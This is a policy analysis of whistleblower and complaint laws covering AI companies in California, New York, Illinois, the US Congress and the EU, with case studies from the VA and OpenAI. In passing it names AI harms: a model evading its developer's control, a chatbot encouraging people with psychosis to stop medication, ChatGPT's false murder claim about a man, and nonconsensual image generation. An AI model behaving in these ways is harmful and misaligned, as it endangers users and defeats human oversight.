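California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have heavier duties. The law's whistleblower sections supplement section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an older statute that lets any employee report a suspected breach of the law.

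That older right became more useful because SB 53 created new legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company skips a test that it promised in its framework, it breaks the law, and an employee who reports this is protected. Before SB 53, the employee would often have been reporting only a broken promise. Employees can also report false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to report serious incidents. LawAI considers this wider set of reportable problems the law's main success. However, if a framework is vague, an employee has few specific commitments to cite.

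SB 53 goes further for *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger that breaks no law if it is specific and substantial and results from a "catastrophic risk". The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

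- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The delusions linked to ChatGPT would fall outside this definition. Even a thousand deaths would not count if they resulted from separate conversations, because no single incident would pass the threshold. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is also too small, and that employees can rarely estimate the toll of a new kind of AI failure precisely. It is also unclear which employees are covered. Depending on how broadly the term is read, it could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

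Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate agency. LawAI criticizes the lack of a confidentiality requirement for external reports, but *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, cites an existing rule that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

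A more serious weakness is that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so a safety engineer may be free to report a lawful danger that the attorney general cannot act on. From January 2027 the attorney general must send legislators a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must first show that their report was probably a contributing factor. The developer then has to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence". If a safety engineer with good reviews lost their job two weeks after calling the attorney general, the timing and the reviews might satisfy the first test, and the company would need solid evidence in reply, such as a redundancy list that predates the call. A court can grant temporary relief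 while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten colleagues when deciding whether to do so. It can also award legal fees.

The threat of a lawsuit matters more than the state's penalty. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, while a large developer that violates its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

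SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. An earlier version of the bill did, and the Assembly committee lists their removal among the changes made to address opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. LawAI notes that AI companies frequently use contractors for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so the law excludes some of the people most likely to see a dangerous result first. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but the outcome would be uncertain.

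### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 removed all of these protections. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

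New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but Section 740 of the state's labour law does, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as having none. Section 740 counts former employees and independent contractors as employees, according to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. Many AI workers would therefore be better protected under New York's general statute than under California's AI law.

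Illinois stayed closer to California, with an almost identical definition of "covered employee" in *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315). From January 2027, the law will prohibit retaliation against covered employees who report a breach of the Act or a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

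Illinois's SB 315 requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all of this, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. The amendment may matter more, because the AI law itself creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act.

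### Bills in Congress

Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and a reasonable belief would be enough to justify a report. Protection would apply to reports made to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem.

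Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, they could sue the employer in federal court, with a right to a jury trial. Successful claimants would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. A company could not use an exit agreement to stop employees from reporting to the authorities, but it could probably still bar them from speaking publicly, since the bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

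The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025, and the bill tracker Legisletter's page *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals. A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also contains a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

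Federal legislation could also remove protection. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of organisations opposed any such measure because of the threat to whistleblowers inside AI companies.

Other bills cover narrower groups. On 9 October 2026, three members of the House introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). It would protect current and former employees who report breaches of consumer protection or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission, and would offer them incentives to report. An employee could probably use it to report that a company had lied to customers about a chatbot's safety, but not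 to report a danger the company had not lied about.

The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act on 21 May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill concerns federal contractors, so it would do little for a freelance tester at an AI company with only private customers. It deals with retaliation that a federal employee orders, such as an official telling an AI supplier to remove an engineer for reporting a defect in a military system.

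### Internal channels at AI companies

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law's transparency rules. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, through permanent notices at work or in writing once a year.

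SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process, so companies can still run very different channels. LawAI identifies several choices that could discourage reports. A company might put its in-house lawyers in charge, although their duty is to the company and not to the person reporting. It might let only a small safety team use the channel, which would make an anonymous report easier to trace. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report.

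The law also uses two different tests of belief. An employee may use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a serious danger, but to sue over retaliation they need "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

This minimum meets only part of what the 2024 letter requested. Covered employees can now report anonymously through a channel that reaches directors, and a company may not use a contract to stop them from taking protected concerns to the authorities. There is still no independent expert organisation to receive reports. SB 53 also does not protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, so a departing employee still loses something important by signing away the right to criticise a company publicly.

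### A contractor with a lawful danger to report

Suppose a freelance tester for a large AI developer finds that in long conversations its new chatbot often encourages people with psychosis to stop taking their medication. Managers read her findings and release the chatbot anyway. Assume this breaks no law and no promise in the company's published framework.

| Law or bill | Covers contractors? | Covers dangers that break no law? |
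|---|---|---|
| EU Directive with Article 87 | Yes | Only conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| California, SB 53 | No | Catastrophic risks, if a covered employee reports them |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently not | Catastrophic risks, if a covered employee reports them |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |

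If her contract falls under the law of an EU country, the Directive covers her. Because the release was lawful, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that it might not have been in order to be protected. She may well have them. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a tester who is not a lawyer could reasonably think that ignoring her findings breached this duty.

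An insider who has tested a developer's chatbot could send her results to the AI Office's inbox anonymously. She should learn within 14 working days whether the office can take the case and, in an ordinary case, within three months what it has done. If the office finds no breach, she would still be protected as long as she reasonably believed what she reported, and she could challenge the developer if it ended her contract over the report. But the office would have no breach to act on, so the chatbot could stay in use.

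In California, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her, because she is a contractor. Even if the company hired her onto its safety team, she could not report this danger under SB 53, since separate conversations that each harm one person do not amount to a catastrophic risk. If the company had also skipped a test promised in its framework, she could report that under SB 53 as an employee.

She could still call the attorney general's hotline or write to the AI Office from California, but neither report would give her a claim under these whistleblower laws if the developer stopped giving her work. She would have a much better case in New York, where section 740 covers independent contractors and dangers to public health.

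### Objections to broad protection

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor could use details of a training method, and an attacker could use a description of an unfixed security flaw. Protecting contractors and former staff increases the number of people who might disclose this information.

Most of the protections described here address the risk of leaks by limiting who may receive a report. SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect disclosures to managers and public authorities, but not to newspapers. California exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from its public records law and bars trade secrets from the yearly summary. The signatories of the 2024 letter also accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. An agency that stores these reports could still leak them or suffer a break-in. That is a good reason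 to use secure systems and limit who can read the reports, but not a good reason to allow retaliation. Grassley's bill would also protect people who report weak security, so it might help companies prevent some thefts.

Disagreements over judgement are harder to settle. Researchers can disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, and managers eventually have to decide. If everyone who lost the argument could take it to a regulator, managers might share less information with staff, and agencies might spend their time on internal disputes. For this reason, LawAI sees some merit in California's decision to cover only a narrow group of employees, since people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

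A broader rule need not protect every disagreement. Federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The word "specific" excludes general unease. An employee who reported that a model gave usable weapons instructions in 30 of 100 trials might qualify, while one who thought the company was moving too fast would not. OpenAI's testers, who felt that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, probably would not have qualified either. Meeting the standard protects an employee from punishment, but the regulator can still conclude that the managers were right.

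Employers may also fear that a poor performer will file a report to become harder to dismiss. SB 53 makes this possible, because once the employee shows that the report probably played a part in the dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But a weaker standard would favour companies in the many cases where outsiders cannot tell why someone lost their job. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and the two sides disagree about the reason. When the evidence in such a dispute is unclear, the employer usually loses in California if the employee has met the initial burden.

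## What past whistleblower cases show

In September 2026 a US appeals court revived the case of a technology specialist who lost his job at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) after warning that an AI tool was slowing disability claims. The VA had withdrawn the tool in 2021 for much the same reason. More than five years after he lost his job, the court decided only that he was entitled to a hearing.

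### The Veterans Affairs claims tool

Veterans who apply for disability benefits describe their condition in their own words. The VA has to translate that description into one of its categories, such as "tinnitus" for "ringing in the ear", before staff can start work on the claim. The VA's Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface (CAAPI) used a machine-learning classifier to do this automatically. The agency expected the tool to cut three to five days from decisions and save $1.5 million in labour, according to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026).

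There was some basis for optimism. Federal News Network reported that Zach Goldfine, the VA's deputy chief technology officer for benefits, said a backlog at the translation step had added five days to each decision. *Using machine learning to deliver veterans' benefits faster*, an official account by the Presidential Innovation Fellows of what appears to be the same tool under an earlier name, reports that the share of claims the VA's systems opened without staff rose from 6.9% in June 2019 to 40.5% in June 2020. But that figure measures how much work the VA had automated, and veterans could still be waiting just as long for a decision.

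The specialist joined the VA in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, through a federal programme that brings technologists into government. He tested CAAPI and found that it "was giving wrong predictions". In March 2021 he told his supervisor that its claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth". In a larger analysis of 716,000 claims, he found that the tool slowed processing by five days on average and by nine weeks for complicated submissions.

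*Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), an unsigned article by a VA fellow, reports a very similar result and helps explain it. The article compares claims opened by the tool with claims the VA opened manually. The tool opened claims a few hours faster, in 3.59 days on average compared with 3.77. But the VA then took longer to finish those claims, for an average total of 88.2 days compared with 83.

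The author also estimated that each day cut from opening a claim shortened the whole process by only about 0.7 days. Even opening claims instantly would therefore have saved at most 2.6 days, less than the three to five days promised for the tool. Far more of the delay came later, while staff gathered evidence and repeatedly added or removed labels on each claim.

No veteran could have noticed a five-day difference, because processing times had a standard deviation of about 72 days. The difference is visible only across a very large number of claims. If the tool had opened just one in twenty of the 716,000 claims, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.4 days, so a five-day gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

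The comparison is weaker evidence that the tool caused the delay, because the VA did not assign claims to it at random. Claims the tool opened listed fewer medical conditions on average (9 versus 11), which should have made them easier, but they also passed through more offices. The author suggested "possible operational inefficiencies" as the cause and thought a new version might help.

In April 2021 the fellow published, with the VA's approval, a blog post about the problems. The agency then repackaged CAAPI and put it back into use "without any modification to the classifier that underpins the API". He took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. By July the VA had withdrawn the tool because its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed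 him on 7 July, although it had rated his performance "Fully Successful".

### What the appeals court decided

A federal employee who alleges retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases. If the office closes the investigation or fails to respond, the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes, according to *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* from the Congressional Research Service.

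The Board will hear the appeal only if it has jurisdiction. According to a decision by the Merit Systems Protection Board (2020), an employee who has already gone to the Special Counsel must, to establish jurisdiction, make "nonfrivolous allegations" that they made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to the agency's action against them. They do not yet have to prove either. The Board dismissed the fellow's appeal at this stage.

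The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision on 22 September 2026. Federal employees can report "gross mismanagement" as well as breaches of the law, according to a court petition quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Bolanos-Reynoso v. Department of Agriculture*. The judges found the fellow's disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". The VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, and the judges considered it plausible that using the unmodified tool on live claims was a serious error that reasonable people could not dispute.

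The ruling settled only jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether the VA had retaliated, and the agency can still defend its reasons for removing him. A concurring opinion cautioned that the decision should not discourage experiments to reduce the backlog. It added that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns, Santiago reported.

The fellow could bring this case because he worked for the government. A data scientist who found the same problem at a private insurer might have no claim, since a slow tool does not necessarily break the law and falls well short of a catastrophic risk as defined in California's SB 53.

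VA staff still have concerns about automated claims processing. In July 2026 Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that claims technologies were producing incorrect information, according to *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). Her account is second-hand, and another large comparison of claims would be needed to show how common the errors are.

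### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Employers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for reporting a problem. They hold the emails, appraisals and minutes that might reveal their reasons, while the employee may have little more than a sequence of dates. A manager may both resent an engineer's report and have real complaints about the engineer's work. An engineer who copies a confidential file to support the report may also break a rule, which gives the employer a separate reason for dismissal.

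In an ordinary civil case, the person who sues has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. US federal whistleblower law divides the burden of proof between the two sides, much as SB 53 does. A federal employee can establish that their report contributed to the action taken against them by showing that the official responsible knew about the report and acted soon afterwards (the "knowledge/timing test"). The agency then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

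Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an employer would have dismissed an engineer even without the engineer's report. If the engineer had to prove that the report made the difference, they would lose, because the chance that it did is only 40%. Under the divided burden, the engineer only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A 60% chance would meet the ordinary standard of proof but probably not the higher one, although courts do not attach an exact percentage to the higher standard.

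An employer can still win a whistleblower case by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway, but the standard of proof is high. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report for December 16, 2022* (2022) summarises a case in which an employee who had gone to an inspector general met the knowledge/timing test, and the agency failed to prove that it would have removed him anyway. In *Stenson v. Department of Justice*, described in Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report for September 5, 2025* (2025), the agency met the standard, and the appeals court upheld the decision in its favour.

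The timing seems to support the VA fellow's case, since the chief technology officer recommended ending his contract within about two months of hearing his concerns in May. His performance rating would also make it hard for the agency to blame poor work. But the VA might argue that it had always planned to end the contract that summer. A record of that plan from before March 2021 would be much stronger evidence than a manager's recollection years later.

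An official investigator can obtain records that the employee cannot. In another VA case, which did not involve AI, a probationary employee alleged that the agency had removed her for reporting breaches of its property rules. The Office of Special Counsel (2025) found strong evidence of retaliation and sent its findings to the VA in November 2024. The VA did not agree to reinstate her, so the office took the case to the Board, which halted the removal indefinitely. Such an order matters greatly to an employee who cannot go years without a salary.

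### Two disputes at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke company policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

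The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The researchers might have broken a policy, and OpenAI might still have treated them more harshly because of their views. It would help to know what happened to other employees who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety, but OpenAI holds those records. What the researchers were authorised to tell METR also matters, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. An employee who gives METR information without permission may therefore have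 less protection than one who sends it to the state attorney general.

The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had objected to a product launch shortly before. The timing could help her show that the two were connected, but her objection would first have to count as a protected report, and not every objection to a launch does. If it concerned neither a breach of the law nor a danger that the law covers, the burden of proof would never shift to the company. The public accounts do not establish why OpenAI dismissed her or the three researchers.

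### Thirty whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in how whistleblowers in other industries behave and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before the current AI industry, and 73% took place in the United States. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

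The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. These covered the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, each step of the report, the person's motives and the consequences. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range. For example, they found retaliation in 17 cases and could not tell whether it had occurred in three others, so they put the rate at 57–67%.

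At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) seemed to have some moral motive. People often had several motives, and at least ten also held a grudge. Because whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as altruistic, Beri and Baker compared different people's accounts and looked at what each stood to gain.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to an outside body. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Common deterrents included fear of retaliation (43–83%), social pressure (47–77%) and doubt that anyone would act (40–83%). The ranges are wide because the sources often did not mention what made a person hesitate.

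Retaliation was most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four whistleblowers received death threats, including Christoph Meili, who worked for the Union Bank of Switzerland. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17–30%.

Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, were later identified. The source of the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, remained anonymous.

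### How far the thirty cases support the recommendations

Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 of 30 cases. Even if they had drawn those cases at random from all whistleblowers, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. But they drew only on well-known cases, and a larger sample of such cases would not fix the bias this creates.

A dismissal can make a case famous, so the study may exaggerate how often employers retaliate. An employee whose manager quietly corrects a problem is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, which makes internal reporting look less effective than it is. Such lists also leave out people whose employers silenced them before anyone heard their story. Beri and Baker point out that other research has found the same move from internal to external reporting, so this pattern is probably not just a result of studying famous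 cases. They acknowledge that the low rate of anonymity probably does result from that selection, because a named person makes a better news story.

The sample leaves out people who stayed silent, which matters most for the findings on deterrents. Even the people in it who feared retaliation reported. Suppose 45% of people who report wrongdoing are afraid. If 45% of those who stay silent are also afraid, fear would not explain their silence, but if 90% were, it probably would. The researchers recorded what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but found too little to publish as separate data.

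The ten recommendations are for a central office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies, and protect or pay the people who made them. Some follow fairly directly from the cases, while others depend on different evidence.

| Recommendation | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay a large share of the penalty | Experiments, economic theory and the US securities programme |
| 2. Set penalties above the expected gain from breaking the law | Economic theory |
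| 3. Prohibit retaliation, ideally with active enforcement | Retaliation in at least 17 of the 30 cases |
| 4. Offer witness protection after threats of violence | Death threats in four cases |
| 5. Accept anonymous reports, online or through a lawyer | General reasoning, since only four people sought anonymity |
| 6. Protect identities with strong cybersecurity | General reasoning |
| 7. Give the office enough staff and money | Understaffing in the securities programme |
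| 8. Publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training | Slow starts at earlier programmes |
| 9. Build trust, for example through public endorsements | Doubt about action in at least 12 cases |
| 10. Advise people who are considering a report | The authors' impression of distress, and a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers |

The case for protection is the strongest, because retaliation causes serious harm whether or not it also deters reports. Some independent evidence also supports the advice service. In the pharmaceutical study, half of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. An adviser could also help with legal questions, such as whether an employee has reasonable cause to think an unreleased model breaks a rule.

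The sample is a poor guide to who should be allowed to report. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, which Beri and Baker consider compatible with the 62% figure at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But more than a third of the SEC's whistleblowers were not insiders. One outsider in the sample, Harry Markopolos, reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. An AI office that accepted reports only from employees would turn away people like him.

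### Paying for information

The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. From 2010 to 2023 its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties. But few people who send a tip receive money. In the 2024 financial year the agency received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 whistleblowers, or roughly one for every 530 tips. An award may relate to a tip from several years earlier, so this ratio is not a success rate.

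The 30 cases cannot show whether rewards work. Money played a part in at least eight, but only four people used a formal process that could have paid them. Markopolos was the only one who might have acted for money alone. Beri and Baker rely instead on the SEC's record and on a review of experiments, which found that rewards made people more likely to report. The SEC's record is encouraging, but the total recovered does not show how many of the violations the agency would have found without paying for tips.

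Beri and Baker argue that even if rewards attract false reports, as some object, compliance suffers only if those reports succeed. A company that expected to pay fines whether or not it obeyed the law would have less reason to obey. An office can prevent this by reliably rejecting false reports, but sorting them takes staff. Critics say the SEC team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. With 24,980 tips in a year, each person would have had to handle about 500 to 830, while true reports waited in the same queue as false ones.

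Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker say that experiments on this have produced conflicting results. In the pharmaceutical study, whistleblowers who could receive 15–25% of the money recovered still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. But the study included only people who had reported, so it could not detect anyone put off by the prospect of payment.

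If a whistleblower's reward were larger than the company's penalty, the company and an employee could arrange a violation, report it and share the profit. Auditors may not need a full reward because they already have strong reasons to report what they find. Beri and Baker also warn that a very generous scheme could make AI companies resist other rules, such as audits, and suggest that governments might introduce rewards gradually.

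One proposal would pay AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the penalty unless the penalty was very high, because these people may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. Existing AI penalties are too small for a percentage to achieve much. A 30% share of California's maximum penalty for violating a safety framework would be $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

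## Complaints to regulators by affected people and civil society groups

A person harmed by an AI system can describe what happened to them, such as a rejected job application or a false statement about their past, and ask a regulator to find out why. They usually have no test results or internal emails to send with the complaint. The laws that allow these complaints differ mostly in what the regulator must do after receiving one.

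### The right to complain under the AI Act

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, people and organisations do not need a specific interest in a matter to complain about it under Article 85 of the AI Act. A trade union could therefore complain about a hiring tool without first finding a rejected applicant, and a mother could complain about a chatbot that only her son had used.

Finding the right authority is harder. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems, including ChatGPT, whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems and remain responsible for most businesses that use AI. If an employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, a complaint about OpenAI's product would go to the AI Office,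 but a complaint about what the employer did with it would go to a national authority. A rejected applicant may not know which company's model the employer used.

The AI Office can respond to a complaint by demanding documents or inspecting premises, even before it opens a formal investigation. Fines for companies reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

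Complainants have far fewer rights than the companies they complain about. Article 85 does not guarantee them a reply or set the authority a deadline. A company under investigation by the AI Office can see the preliminary findings, get access to the file and offer binding commitments to end the case. The new articles on these proceedings give complainants no role, although the office must publish its final decision. When a national authority asks the office to look into a system, the office has four months to say whether it will act. A complainant with good enough evidence might therefore do better to persuade a national authority to make that request.

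The Act's drafters assumed that other laws already gave people effective remedies (Recital 170). That assumption matters more now that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. For the moment, a complaint under the AI Act is most useful against practices that the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026 these have included AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, a problem that became widely known through the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok. People can also complain about breaches of the transparency rules, such as a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI.

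### What a data protection complaint adds

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

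A reviewer at OpenAI who did not know Holmen would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The AI Act would have been little help to Holmen, because its accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, not to chatbots in general.

noyb relied instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Norway also applies. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. noyb argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not satisfy this rule. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

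Only people whose own data is at issue can use the GDPR's main complaint procedure, so it is open to fewer people than Article 85. But it gives them much more:

- The authority must handle the complaint, investigate it as far as appropriate, and report its progress and outcome.
- If the authority does not handle the complaint, or gives no news within three months, the complainant can take it to court.
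- The complainant can also challenge the authority's decision in court. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that judges must review such decisions in full.
- A non-profit organisation active in data protection can do all of this for the complainant. Member states may also let such groups complain without anyone's mandate.

A complainant still cannot force the authority to punish anyone. In September 2024 the same court ruled that an authority need not fine a company, or use its other corrective powers, for every breach it finds. The right to sue mainly prevents the authority from ignoring a complaint, a protection Article 85 does not provide.

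Representation matters because few people could write a legal complaint about a language model's training data on their own. Holmen could supply the model's answer and identify it as false, but he relied on noyb for lawyers. The EU may still change these rules, as proposed amendments to the GDPR were under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

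### The right to an explanation

People often need an explanation of an AI decision before they can complain about it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that without an explanation, consumers cannot detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a business or public body bases on the system's output, and it applies to most of the Annex III categories of high-risk system, including hiring. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must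 provide the explanation, so a job applicant would ask the employer, not the software vendor. An employer that received only "recommend" or "do not recommend" from the system might have little to pass on.

The GDPR already gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice applied this right to a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data were used in the check and how, in terms an ordinary person could understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. This right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act could also help a job applicant when a recruiter looked at the software's recommendation and then made the final choice.

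It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 today. The 2026 amendments did not change it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Until December 2027, an employer could plausibly reply that it has no high-risk system.

Some people may wait much longer, because the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. If a hiring tool went on sale in 2026 and its design never changed much, applicants might never gain a right to an explanation under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

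### Alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. The panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the provider. The Commission can then request information from the provider, evaluate the model and, if necessary, demand changes.

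Unlike an Article 85 complaint, an alert about risk does not have to allege a breach. This makes it one of the few EU routes for reporting a danger that may be lawful, such as a chatbot that encourages people with psychosis to stop taking their medication. But only the panel can send an alert. A patient group or an outside researcher would first have to convince its members, and the Act does not oblige them to consider outside submissions. The Commission can also decide not to act.

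| Provision | Who can use it | What they can expect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The authority takes the complaint into account | Applies, but most high-risk duties do not yet |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | An explanation from the deployer | Formally applies, but probably of little use before December 2027 |
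| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | The Commission may investigate | Applies |
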